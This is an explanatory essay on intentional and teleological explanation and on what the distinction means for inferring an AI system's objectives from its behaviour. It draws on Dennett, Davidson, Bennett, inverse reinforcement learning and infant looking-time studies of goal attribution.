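# Intentional and teleological explanation in inferring an AI system's objectives from its behaviour

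## What are intentional and teleological explanations?

People commonly explain behaviour either by citing what an agent believes and wants, which philosophers call intentional explanation, or by citing the end that the behaviour serves, which is called teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal). *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) compares the two using an old riddle, "Why did the chicken cross the road?" The teleological answer is "To get to the other side", and the intentional answer is "It wanted to be on the other side." Either answer will do in conversation, and someone who accepts one will probably accept the other.

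Csibra and Gergely nevertheless find two differences. The first is timing, since being on the other side comes after the crossing, whereas wanting to be there comes before it. The second is what makes an explanation succeed. A causal explanation succeeds if it identifies an earlier condition that made the event happen. A teleological explanation succeeds if the outcome justifies the action, so crossing must have been a sensible way to get to the other side in the circumstances. The answer about wanting has features of both. A want exists before the action, as a cause does, but people who hear this answer check whether crossing made sense for a chicken with that want, not whether the chicken could have crossed without it. Csibra and Gergely call this the "double nature" of explanations that cite mental states.

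Teleological explanation has long raised the worry that it makes the future act on the past, but the philosopher Matthew Tugby thinks this worry rests on a misunderstanding. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) points out that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. A cutting that never happens cannot cause anything. If that is right, something in the present or the past must make a teleological explanation true. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what that something is, so the word "teleological" has acquired several senses.

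### Beliefs, desires and preferences

In *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, Peters (2019) describes a commuter who arrives late at the station, sees a train about to leave and starts running. The intentional explanation is that she believes the train is leaving and that running will help her catch it, and she wants to catch it. The teleological explanation is that the train is leaving, running will help her catch it, and catching one's train to work is desirable. This explanation does not refer to her mental states. If she is mistaken and the train is going to the depot, running towards it will not get her to work, and only her false belief makes sense of the run.

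Decision theorists replace everyday talk of wants with the more exact notion of a preference ordering, which is a ranking of options or outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists two standard conditions for this ranking. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, even if it ranks them equal. Transitivity means that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. When a ranking of finitely many options meets both conditions, a utility function can represent it by giving higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to options ranked equal. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters.

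Theorists use lotteries to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's number is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

A preference ordering contains more information than a bare goal. The University of Toronto's lecture notes on utility theory, *2534 Lecture 2*, compare the goal "coffee" with the ranking coffee, then orange juice, then tea. Unlike the goal, the ranking is a guide to what the drinker will do if the coffee has run out or takes half an hour to arrive.

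Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, and hold that this judgement explains the choice. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences instead merely represent how an agent chooses or is disposed to choose. Intentional explanation requires the first view, because if "she prefers coffee" only summarises how she chooses, it cannot also explain why she chooses that way.

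### Three senses of "teleological"

In one sense, "goal-directed" describes organisation towards an outcome. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, so that the room returns to the set point after someone opens a window. Warm-blooded animals keep their body temperature steady in a similar way. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and colleagues proposed that calling an animal or a machine goal-directed meant only "purpose controlled by feed-back", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). Someone who uses the word this way makes no claim about minds. Tugby also counts thermostats and house plants as goal-directed systems, but does not think that every such system is a purposeful agent. Goal-directedness in this sense comes in degrees, since some systems can reach their outcome despite more kinds of disturbance than others.

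The word can also refer to selection for an effect. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the standard analysis in the 1970s: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Many later philosophers explained the "because" by natural selection. Their accounts distinguish a function from a lucky use, such as a nose holding up glasses, which isn't why any animal has a nose. Tugby gives the behavioural example of a donkey curling its top lip, which exposes an organ that senses pheromones. The donkey seems to be laughing, but exposing the organ is the benefit that helps to explain why donkeys have such a lip.

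Some philosophers extend the idea to what an organism acquires within its lifetime, such as a new concept or antibody. The idea needs this extension to cover machines that learn. With this extension, the selected function of a trait or behaviour is the effect that led natural selection, learning or training to keep it.

Csibra and Gergely use a further sense, in which an action is justified as a means to an end. Under their principle of rational action, an observer explains an action by a goal if the action is the best available way to reach that goal in the circumstances. The goal itself need not be a good one. According to Peters, Gergely and Csibra treat a goal simply as the state in which a system is built to end up, while other psychologists follow Aristotle more closely and hold that a goal explains an action only because it is worth pursuing.

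The same behaviour can be teleological in one of these senses and not in another. A heart with a hole in it has the selected function of pumping blood even when it pumps too little to keep the animal alive. A device that came together by accident might hold a room at 20 degrees without any history of selection. A clever move in a board game can be the best means to winning although neither evolution nor practice favoured that move.

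### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most influential account of how such explanations apply to machines. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three strategies for doing this, which he calls stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle for a whole game of chess, but it would be a "pointless and herculean labor". People use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine is not plugged in.

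From the design stance, the player makes predictions from the program and assumes each part will do its job. People do the same when they expect a typewriter bell to ring near the margin without knowing anything about the metal inside. These predictions rely on the notion of function, which Dennett describes as "purpose-relative or teleological", and they fail when a part malfunctions.

By 1971 the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player supposes that the computer has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), constraints (the rules and the position) and information. The player then works out the most rational move and predicts that the computer will make it. This assumes that the machine will function as designed and that the design is optimal, so a flaw in the program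 can make the prediction wrong.

"Intentional" is a technical term here. It covers beliefs, hopes and fears as well as intentions, and does not mean "deliberate". Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This is as-if attribution, since he does not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. A player who speaks instead of its "information-store" and "goal-specifications" will make the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical, so one person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

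Dennett applies the word "teleological" only to the design stance, but the intentional stance also involves goals. In the chess example, rationality means only "optimal design relative to a goal". He also argues that an observer may expect the intentional stance to work on unfamiliar creatures, say on a distant planet, because natural selection gives reason to think they are well designed for their needs. Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires therefore also involves an assumption about what the behaviour is good for.

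### Reading an objective off behaviour

The same issues arise in mathematical form in artificial intelligence. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so it fully describes a system's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions and represents the objective. In reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. An early paper, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), describes the problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the result as a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations.

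It is not obvious whether explaining behaviour by a reward function is intentional or teleological. A reward function ranks states, as a preference ordering does, so one can read it as a record of what the agent prefers. One can equally read it as the end that the behaviour serves, without attributing preferences to any agent.

Inferring an AI system's objectives from its behaviour requires some version of the assumption that the behaviour serves an end, which can be called the teleological premise. In its weak form, the premise is that an observer can describe the behaviour as a good means to some end. In its strong form, it is that the behaviour occurs because it serves that end. A stone rolling down a hillside meets only the weak form. Its path is a good way to reach the valley floor, but the stone would roll the same way whatever lay at the bottom.

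The difference matters because people infer objectives to predict behaviour. A driving policy recorded on one set of roads may be of little help on another, while the objective behind it, to arrive soon and hit nothing, may carry over. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) note in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that if a system behaves as if it had a certain goal or belief, people can make reasonable predictions about situations where thorough safety testing is not feasible. They also derive limits on such predictions, even assuming that a model of the world guides the system's behaviour.

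Suppose a cleaning robot turns left at the kitchen door every evening and reaches its charger by the shortest route, so the weak form of the premise holds. Then someone moves the charger to the right. The robot will turn right if it has been steering by the charger's signal. But if a bent wheel has been pulling it to the left, it will go left again, and a prediction based on the inferred objective "reach the charger" will be false.

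The strong form does not remove the risk altogether. Training might reward the robot for reaching the charger, but always with the charger in the same place, and so produce only a habit of turning left. Reaching the charger is the habit's selected function, because the habit exists as a result of getting the robot there. But if someone moves the charger, the robot will still turn left, even when that takes it away from the charger. We can use an outcome to predict behaviour in new conditions only if the system is organised towards that outcome, which a history of selection does not guarantee.

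Some of the AI literature treats "intentional" and "teleological" as synonyms, which obscures these distinctions. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define teleological explanations as having the pattern "x happened in order to bring about y", and add that this mode of explanation is "also called intentional, purposive, or functional". They had 54 people explain what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios and 382 others rate the explanations. Raters tended to think explanations were better when they seemed more teleological, and people referred to mental states as readily for autonomous vehicles as for human drivers. The broad category does little harm in a study of which explanations people like.

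Other authors use the words more narrowly. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, follows the philosophical tradition in which an agent acts intentionally when its beliefs and desires cause its behaviour. Gyevnar and colleagues illustrate their teleological mode partly with the claim that traffic laws are there to prevent accidents. That explanation would not count as intentional by the narrower standard, since a law has no beliefs. Using a single word for both kinds of explanation makes it easy to move from "the car's braking serves to protect pedestrians" to "the car wants to protect pedestrians" without noticing that the second claim needs its own evidence.

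## Is explanation by beliefs and preferences a kind of teleological explanation?

Saying that a car brakes in order to protect pedestrians may require less evidence than saying that it wants to protect them, depending on what "in order to" means. Philosophers disagree about what the phrase means. Some think that every purpose is ultimately somebody's want, so anyone who says what a behaviour is for is also making a claim about a mind. Others think that wanting is an advanced form of goal-seeking, and that an observer can identify a system's goal before deciding whether it has a mind. Several philosophers reject the assumption that wants explain actions by causing them, and Stephen Butterfill argues that different actions need different kinds of explanation.

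### Purposes as wants and beliefs

Andrew Woodfield defended the first view in his book *Teleology* (1976). A review by Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) illustrates his analysis with the sentence "Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu." In the simple form of the analysis, this means that Peter took the antibiotic because he wanted to cure his flu and believed that the antibiotic would help. Israel Scheffler also tied teleological explanation to minds. He thought scientists had largely stopped explaining physical objects this way because they no longer attributed beliefs or purposes to them, but that such explanations were still useful for studying people.

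Woodfield first considered definitions that mention only behaviour. Richard Braithwaite had suggested that behaviour is goal-directed if it is "plastic", meaning that it reaches the same outcome by different routes as circumstances vary. Woodfield replied that animals with different goals can reach the same final state, so the final state does not show which goal an animal was pursuing. He also considered requiring that the behaviour benefit the organism, but he imagined a calf with a genetic abnormality that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail is the calf's goal, although it does the calf no good.

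People say that plants, simple animals and machines do things "in order to" achieve results, which is a difficulty for Woodfield. He responded by also counting internal states analogous to wants and beliefs. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept his analysis but object that wants and beliefs may be as hard to explain as goals, and that he says little about them. The analogues make this problem worse, because the obvious way to identify an analogue of a want is as a state that directs the system towards some outcome, which already uses the idea of a goal.

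Someone who holds Woodfield's view can also trace a machine's purposes to the people who built it. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes software that monitors users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. A full explanation of why it errs in this direction has to include the designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help, not just how the software works. Popa concludes that the goals of AI systems depend on human goals, even when a system sets its own sub-goals. This is a reasonable account of what the software is for, and Popa uses it to decide who is responsible when the software fails. But an observer cannot use it to predict what the software will do in situations the designers did not foresee.

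Donald Davidson added that wants and beliefs explain actions by causing them. Many philosophers of the time thought that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus with his article *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Kietzmann (2022) sets out his argument in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*. A "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude, such as a want, and a belief that the action will satisfy it. Suppose a man who exercises wants to lose weight and thinks exercise would help. He has a reason to exercise, but he may be exercising to please a friend instead. Something must distinguish a reason he merely has from the reason he acts on, and Davidson proposed that the reason he acts on causes the action. He challenged his opponents to find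 a better way to distinguish them.

Davidson's causal claim is weaker than it may sound, because he did not think psychologists could find strict laws linking wants to actions. He compared explaining an action by a want to saying that a sugar cube dissolved because it was soluble and somebody put it in coffee. Kietzmann also points out that Davidson's explanations are "canonically teleological in form", because they show how an action promotes one of the agent's ends. Davidson thus thought that a primary reason provides both a causal and a teleological explanation.

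### Wanting as a kind of goal-seeking

Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), and Jonathan Bennett started from goals instead. Bennett argues in *Cognitive ethology* (1983) that a theory of belief and desire belongs inside a broader theory of goals, and in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* he calls goal or purpose the "parent concept" of desire. He builds on Taylor's idea that an animal can be built and placed so that a certain action would soon bring about a certain result. For example, a hungry animal may be below a fruit tree, where climbing would lead to eating. As a first attempt, Bennett says that an animal has eating as its goal if it dependably does whatever would lead to eating, whether that is climbing or killing.

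No real animal meets this standard. If Bennett decided to feed an animal only when it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, the animal would go hungry unless he somehow informed it. He therefore revised the rule to "If x registers that it is a/G it does a." Here G is the goal, "a" is any action the animal can perform, and "a/G" means that doing a would bring about G. An animal registers a fact if it has the information, even if it lacks a full belief. Bennett treats belief as a more demanding kind of registration and desire as a more demanding kind of goal. On this view, every explanation by beliefs and desires is also teleological, but some teleological explanations involve neither.

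Such a broad theory may count systems as goal-directed when they have no goals. Woodfield objected to Taylor that a swinging pendulum tends to return to rest but has no goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, makes the same point with a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl from any side. He also shows that complexity alone does not solve the problem, since a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it has two independent forces returning it to rest and still has no goal. He concludes that purely descriptive definitions of this kind fail because they leave out value.

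Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* offers a different remedy, using the example of a thermostat. A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does: its switch closes when the switch's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. Bennett thinks that saying the thermostat "wants" the room to be at about 68 degrees and "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this therefore adds nothing to the explanation, and is false. Under his "unity condition", people may use intentional terms only if they group behaviours that no single mechanistic rule covers.

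An animal that hunts for food is likely to meet this condition. It runs, digs, swims or keeps still, and it responds to many different sights, smells and sounds. These episodes share the fact that the animal had evidence that its movement would get it food. Someone who knows this can predict that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow, which no list of its past movements would support. The condition is a matter of degree, and thousands of different mechanisms make a stronger case than two or three. The mechanisms need not be physically separate, since Bennett allows two of them to share most of their matter.

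The condition also suggests an experiment. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it detects a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. Researchers could give the animal other evidence of leopards, or put it where its usual movement would not help. If it still escapes, perhaps after some trials, then "it avoids leopards" explains cases that "it responds to the smell with that movement" does not. Moving the cleaning robot's charger is the same kind of test.

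Other philosophers objected to the unity condition. Christopher Peacocke complained that it rules out wants in a creature that has only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepts that result for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, but says that a creature that makes the movement in response to a wide variety of clues can meet the condition. Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal would lose its claim to have wants once scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it.

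Bennett himself noticed a more serious gap, which is that the pattern in an animal's behaviour might be a coincidence. He imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By chance, these are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. This gives no reason to expect Joe to hate the next city with wards. Similarly, a freak mutation might give an animal many mechanisms that each help it to get food. "It seeks food" would then accurately summarise the animal's behaviour, but would not explain any of it or predict anything new.

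To fill this gap, Bennett requires an explanation of why the system has *many mechanisms that serve the goal*, not just of why it has each one. The explanation can be that the mechanisms survived evolution because they got food for the animal's ancestors, or that a designer included them for that purpose. It can also be an ability to learn, because an animal that has a goal and learns from experience will probably find new ways to reach it. Bennett's position therefore requires something close to the strong form of the teleological premise. It also requires variety, so a robot whose training gave it only a habit of turning left fails the unity condition, even though the habit has a selected function.

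The best objection to this position concerns the word "registers". Animals act on misleading clues, so an animal must be able to register that an action will bring it food even when it won't. But a state that guides action and can be false is a lot like a belief. If the theory of goals needs such states from the start, it is less clear that goals are more basic than beliefs.

### Explanation by purposes and facts

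George Wilson tried to meet Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. According to Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, Wilson held that a person who acts on a want acts *for the purpose of* satisfying it, and that this relation replaces the causal one in Davidson's account. Davidson could answer that "for the purpose of" itself needs a causal analysis. Speaks thinks that Wilson has a better reply in his account of intention. A student may want to get to class on time and believe that getting up early will help, yet get up early for some other reason. For Wilson, she gets up in order to be on time only if she intends *this particular act* of getting up to have that result. Because the intention is about the act itself, no causal link between the intention and the act is needed. Speaks objects that people do some things for their own sake, and that it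 is hard to see what further purpose such actions have.

Scott Sehon (*Teleological Realism*, 2005) also argues that explanations by purposes do not reduce to causal ones. In reply to Davidson, he asks what the agent would do in other circumstances. Suppose a driver who needs fuel and would like a coffee stops at a service station. If she would have stopped even with the café closed, but would have driven on if the pumps were out of order, then she stopped for fuel. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review in Metapsychology of a later book by Sehon, gives the natural causalist response that the causal chain surely determines which of two reasons a person acted on. On that view, Sehon's questions are a good way to find out which reason was the cause, but they do not remove the need for a cause.

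Fritts reports in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* that critics have long complained that non-causal accounts lack a positive thesis. Kietzmann finds two positive proposals in older work. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves, so the reason a person acts on is the one that is part of this knowledge. Georg Henrik von Wright thought the reason a person acts on is the one that agrees with her understanding of herself and best fits her character and life story. Kietzmann adds that, on Davidson's own account, we interpret other people by looking for the best fit between an action, the situation and what the agent knows, without searching for causes.

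In *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, Rowland Stout (1991) insists that teleological explanation is causal, although philosophers sometimes group him with Wilson and Sehon. To ask why an action happened is to ask what made it happen, and a teleological explanation can answer that question. Stout's disagreement with Davidson is about mental states. When someone says that Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it, most philosophers think the real explanation is that Boris *thought* he could not afford it. Stout rejects this move, which he calls the "internalist shift". He holds that the most basic explanation cites the fact itself, together with a causal process that adapts its results to what is objectively rational. People can then attribute beliefs and intentions to Boris on the basis of this process.

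Mistakes are the obvious problem for Stout. If Boris misread his bank statement and could easily afford the jacket, poverty cannot explain what he did. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) quotes Stout's account of belief, which suggests an answer. Boris believes that he cannot afford the jacket if the process producing his behaviour works on the assumption that he cannot, and this assumption can be false. As with Bennett's registration, however, a false assumption that guides behaviour is hard to tell apart from a false belief.

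### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks both sides are right, but about different actions. In his example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given any flowers. Either fact would justify the purchase, so something must determine which is Ashwin's reason. Butterfill's "Mentalists", who include Davidson, say this depends on Ashwin's state of mind, for example on which belief he acts on. His "Teleologists" say it depends on the function of the action. If buying lilies normally achieves Ashwin's purpose only when the recipient likes lilies, then Sarah's liking them is his reason. Ruth Millikan bases this function on the past successes that led to the present action, while Stout bases it on what such an action is suited to achieve.

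A Teleologist and a Mentalist could agree about every case, because the Teleologist can define a belief by the conditions under which the actions it causes normally succeed, and the Mentalist can define those conditions by what the agent believes. They would still disagree about whether beliefs explain success conditions or the reverse. Butterfill therefore looks for actions that only one of the models fits.

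Butterfill's example for the Teleologist's model is an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learns to press a lever that delivers sugar solution. The experimenters then make the rat ill, which gives it an aversion to the solution, and keep the solution away from it until it recovers. When the rat can use the lever again, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar. It stops only after some of the solution has arrived and it has shown its aversion by avoiding it. Butterfill argues that if a learned association controlled the pressing, the aversion should have reduced it from the start. He concludes that the rat was pressing in order to get sugar. Rats probably cannot think about their reasons as reasons, so he thinks this is a purposive action that the Mentalist cannot explain.

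For the other model, he imagines that Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, while knowing that bad driving will not impress her. Tom has a purpose but is acting irrationally by his own standards. A Teleologist identifies the reasons for an action with the conditions under which it normally succeeds. Those conditions always count in favour of the action, so a Teleologist cannot say that Tom is acting against his reasons.

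The weak point is the claim that a Mentalist cannot explain the rat's behaviour. Butterfill says that, intuitively, the rat still wants the sugar and does not yet know that it has become averse to it. This explains the behaviour by wants and beliefs. He rejects the explanation by arguing that a belief gives an agent a reason only if the agent sees it as a reason. His example is Richard, who favours a subordinate because he wants her good opinion and believes she is rich, although he also thinks that favouritism does not impress rich people. Richard's belief that she is rich makes him act but is not his reason for acting, so a belief can cause an action without being a reason for it. The example does not show that the rat must reflect on its reasons before it can act on a want and a belief. If the rat can act on them without reflecting, Butterfill has distinguished reflective agents from unreflective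 ones, and intentional explanation may apply to both.

Jon Elster's *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) instead distinguishes intentional explanations, which cite results an agent intended, from functional explanations, which cite results that actually occurred and kept the behaviour going. A firm may follow a pricing rule because its managers expect it to raise profits. Or the rule may be common because firms with worse rules went bankrupt, even if no manager understands why it works. Elster argued that functional explanations need a feedback loop of this kind, much as Wright's analysis of function requires that a thing be there because of what it does. He also thought the two processes produce different behaviour, since an agent with foresight can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, while natural selection cannot work that way.

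Elster's distinction concerns how the behaviour arises, and Butterfill's concerns whether the agent appreciates its reasons. The two distinctions can classify the same behaviour differently, as in the case of the rat. Past rewards explain how it came to press the lever, which is close to a functional explanation, but it may press today because it wants sugar.

### Missing goals and future causes

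Any theory that relies on contact with the goal has difficulty explaining behaviour whose goal is never reached or does not exist. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who proposed in 1943 to define purpose by feedback, wrote that "some signals from the goal are necessary" to direct behaviour. Scheffler replied with the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals. Woodfield borrowed a similar example from Wright, in which a fish struggles hopelessly to escape from a net.

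Woodfield and Davidson can easily explain these cases. The cat can want a mouse and believe one is in the hole even though there is no mouse. Taylor's idea fails without Bennett's amendment, because struggling would not in fact free the fish. The amendment solves this because the fish can falsely register that struggling would free it.

Past success can also explain the cat's behaviour, since crouching at mouseholes has often led to a meal. It explains less well why an explorer looks for the Fountain of Youth, which nobody has ever found. According to Butterfill, Millikan would say that a general-purpose mechanism of beliefs and desires produces such actions, so the history of some actions can give new ones a function. This explanation therefore relies on beliefs and desires again, although Millikan defines what they are about by their functions. Sehon can say that the cat's waiting is directed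 at a mouse because of what the cat would do if one came out. The cat example rules out theories that require an actual mouse, but not the main rival theories.

The worry that the future would have to act on the past is even less help in distinguishing them, because all four positions avoid it. Woodfield and Davidson appeal to wants that precede the action. Bennett's claim that climbing would lead to eating is about how the animal is now built and where it is. Stout appeals to a process already at work in the agent. Wilson and Sehon deny that purposes explain actions as causes, so they need no future cause.

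### Deviant causal chains

A harder problem for causal theories is that the right want and belief can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson gave the standard example in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's want and belief caused the movement, and the movement satisfied the want, but he did not drop the man on purpose.

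Causalists usually answer that the want and belief must cause the action "in the right way". Stout points out that this is circular if the only test for the right way is whether the result was an intentional action. He thinks causalists could escape this problem with a better account of causal processes, but Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation* reports that Sehon thinks the proposed repairs fail. Stout mainly objects that causalists have no independent way of attributing intentions, because what a person intends depends on how that person would behave in indefinitely many hypothetical situations.

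Woodfield's full analysis contains one such repair. Peter's want and belief must start and sustain a desire to take an antibiotic. When he also believes that the time is right, this desire must produce an internal state that *controls* the act of taking it. No such state controlled the climber's fingers. But "control" also needs explaining, and the natural explanation is that the state adjusts the movement to bring about the result. Suppose the climber could have dropped the man only by untying a knot. He would have untied it if he had meant to drop the man, but a fit of nerves would have left it tied. The repair therefore seems to add goal-directedness to the want, the belief and the causal link.

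This supports the view that intentional explanation is partly teleological, but does not show that causes are irrelevant. In Alfred Mele's case against Wilson, a man is climbing a ladder to fetch his hat when Martians, without his knowledge, take over his body and move it exactly as he intends. The man intends these movements to get him to his hat, as Wilson requires, but he no longer seems to be climbing. The obvious explanation is that he has stopped producing the movements. If so, an action must both be guided towards an end and originate in the agent in the right way.

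### Which disagreements are about words

Whether to call an explanation by beliefs and desires "teleological" is largely a choice of words. Davidson explains an action as a means to an end, which is enough to make the explanation teleological in the broad sense, and Bennett himself calls intentionality "cognitive teleology". Much of the disagreement between Woodfield and Bennett is also verbal. Woodfield allows analogues of wants and beliefs, and Bennett allows goals and registration that fall short of desire and belief, so they may be describing the same states in a simple animal.

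The dispute about causes is substantive, although it rarely affects predictions. Causalists and their opponents can both find out why the driver stopped by asking what she would have done if the café had been closed or the pumps had been out of order. They can disagree when she would have stopped for either reason alone. In that case, neither closing the café nor shutting off the pumps would have changed what she did, so the two questions do not identify her reason. A causalist can say that only one reason caused her to stop, and that evidence about what happened inside her could show which. Sehon has to find the difference in some other feature of her behaviour, or accept that she stopped for both reasons.

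It is also unclear when a pattern explains behaviour. Bennett's example of Joe applies to every position, because a description that fits all the behaviour observed so far may fit by coincidence. An observer who wants to predict new behaviour needs reason to think the end has helped to produce the pattern, whether through a want, a process of selection or an ability to learn.

The most important disagreement for inferring goals is about whether goals or mental states come first. If Woodfield is right, an observer has to work out wants and beliefs, or their analogues, together, because neither explains an action alone. Stout and Bennett allow the observer to start with how the behaviour adapts to circumstances and attribute mental states later, if at all. Their approach works best when the system has accurate information. When its information is wrong, the observer also needs to know what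 the system takes to be true. Psychologists have tried to find out when infants begin to take this into account.

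## Can an observer attribute goals without attributing beliefs?

Infants cannot describe what they think an agent is doing, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In a habituation experiment, infants watch the same event repeatedly until they lose interest. The experimenters then show them new events. If the infants look longer at one new event than another, the experimenters usually conclude that the infants did not expect it.

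Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Infants watched an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the rectangle. In one test event the small circle made the same jump, now over empty space. In the other it went straight to the large circle. Infants who had learned only what the movement looked like should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new, but the infants in the study looked longer at the familiar jump. Gergely adds in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that the straight path did not revive their interest at all.

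The experimenters also tested whether infants simply like watching things jump over nothing. They showed other infants the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants then looked equally long at the same two test events. Infants therefore expected the straight path only if the earlier jumps had been necessary.

Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, found the effect at nine months but not at six. It remained when they removed cues that an object was moving by itself, although many psychologists then thought that infants attributed goals only to things that seemed to do so. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, later got positive results with younger infants and concluded that the most important behavioural cue to a goal is variability. This resembles Braithwaite's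 idea that goal-directed behaviour reaches the same outcome by different routes.

### The teleological stance

Csibra and Gergely explain these results by the principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action only if the action is the best available means to it. An observer who applies the principle has to relate the action, the end state and the physical surroundings. Csibra and Gergely call this the "teleological stance". It resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that the observer does not attribute any mental states. The observer takes into account that the rectangle is in the circle's way, but need not consider whether the circle *thinks* it is.

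An observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the surroundings can infer the third. In the original experiment, infants knew the goal and the surroundings and predicted the action. Csibra, Bíró, Koós and Gergely tested the other two inferences with 12-month-olds in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003).

To test whether infants could infer a goal, experimenters showed them a large ball following a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap, the large ball went round the barriers, and both left the screen, so the infants never saw a capture. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. Other infants saw the area that had been off screen, where the small ball stopped. They looked longer if the large ball went past the small ball than if it stopped beside it. Csibra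 (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports that Wagner and Carey replicated the chase result.

To see whether infants could infer an obstacle, the experimenters hid the space beneath a jumping ball behind a screen. When they removed the screen, infants looked longer if there was no obstacle. Physics doesn't require an obstacle beneath a jumping ball, so the infants probably expected one because it would have made the jump sensible.

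Imitation studies add to the evidence from looking times. Gergely and colleagues had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most infants copied this method if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around her shoulders. In the blanket condition, the infants seem to have treated her forehead as a substitute for hands she could not use.

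Observers need some such principle because neither a goal nor an action determines the other. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, point out that somebody who wants coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush. Observers ignore this possibility because they assume people use efficient means. Butterfill's lecture notes, *Origins of Mind*, present the inference as planning in reverse, where the observer starts with an action and looks for an outcome that the action is a best available way to bring about. Inverse planning models express the same idea mathematically.

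The 1995 paper described the ability to evaluate an action's rationality as necessary for taking the intentional stance. Premack and Premack (1997) replied in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* that the infants had attributed a goal to the circle, but that nothing showed they had attributed beliefs or rationality to it. An animal that turns left when its target turns left is adjusting its movement to what it perceives, and the Premacks saw no reason to also attribute to it a belief that turning left will work.

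They also objected to treating the shortest path as a test of rationality. A ball might jump higher than it needs to, or turn somersaults on the way over, and a person might walk backwards to a destination. If observers could attribute goals only to efficient agents, they could never see an agent as pursuing a goal badly. Some evidence suggests that infants learn to recognise failed attempts. When 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with an unfamiliar object, they performed the action the adult had apparently intended. Twelve-month-olds did not, although Csibra notes that the task also required them to ignore the result they had seen.

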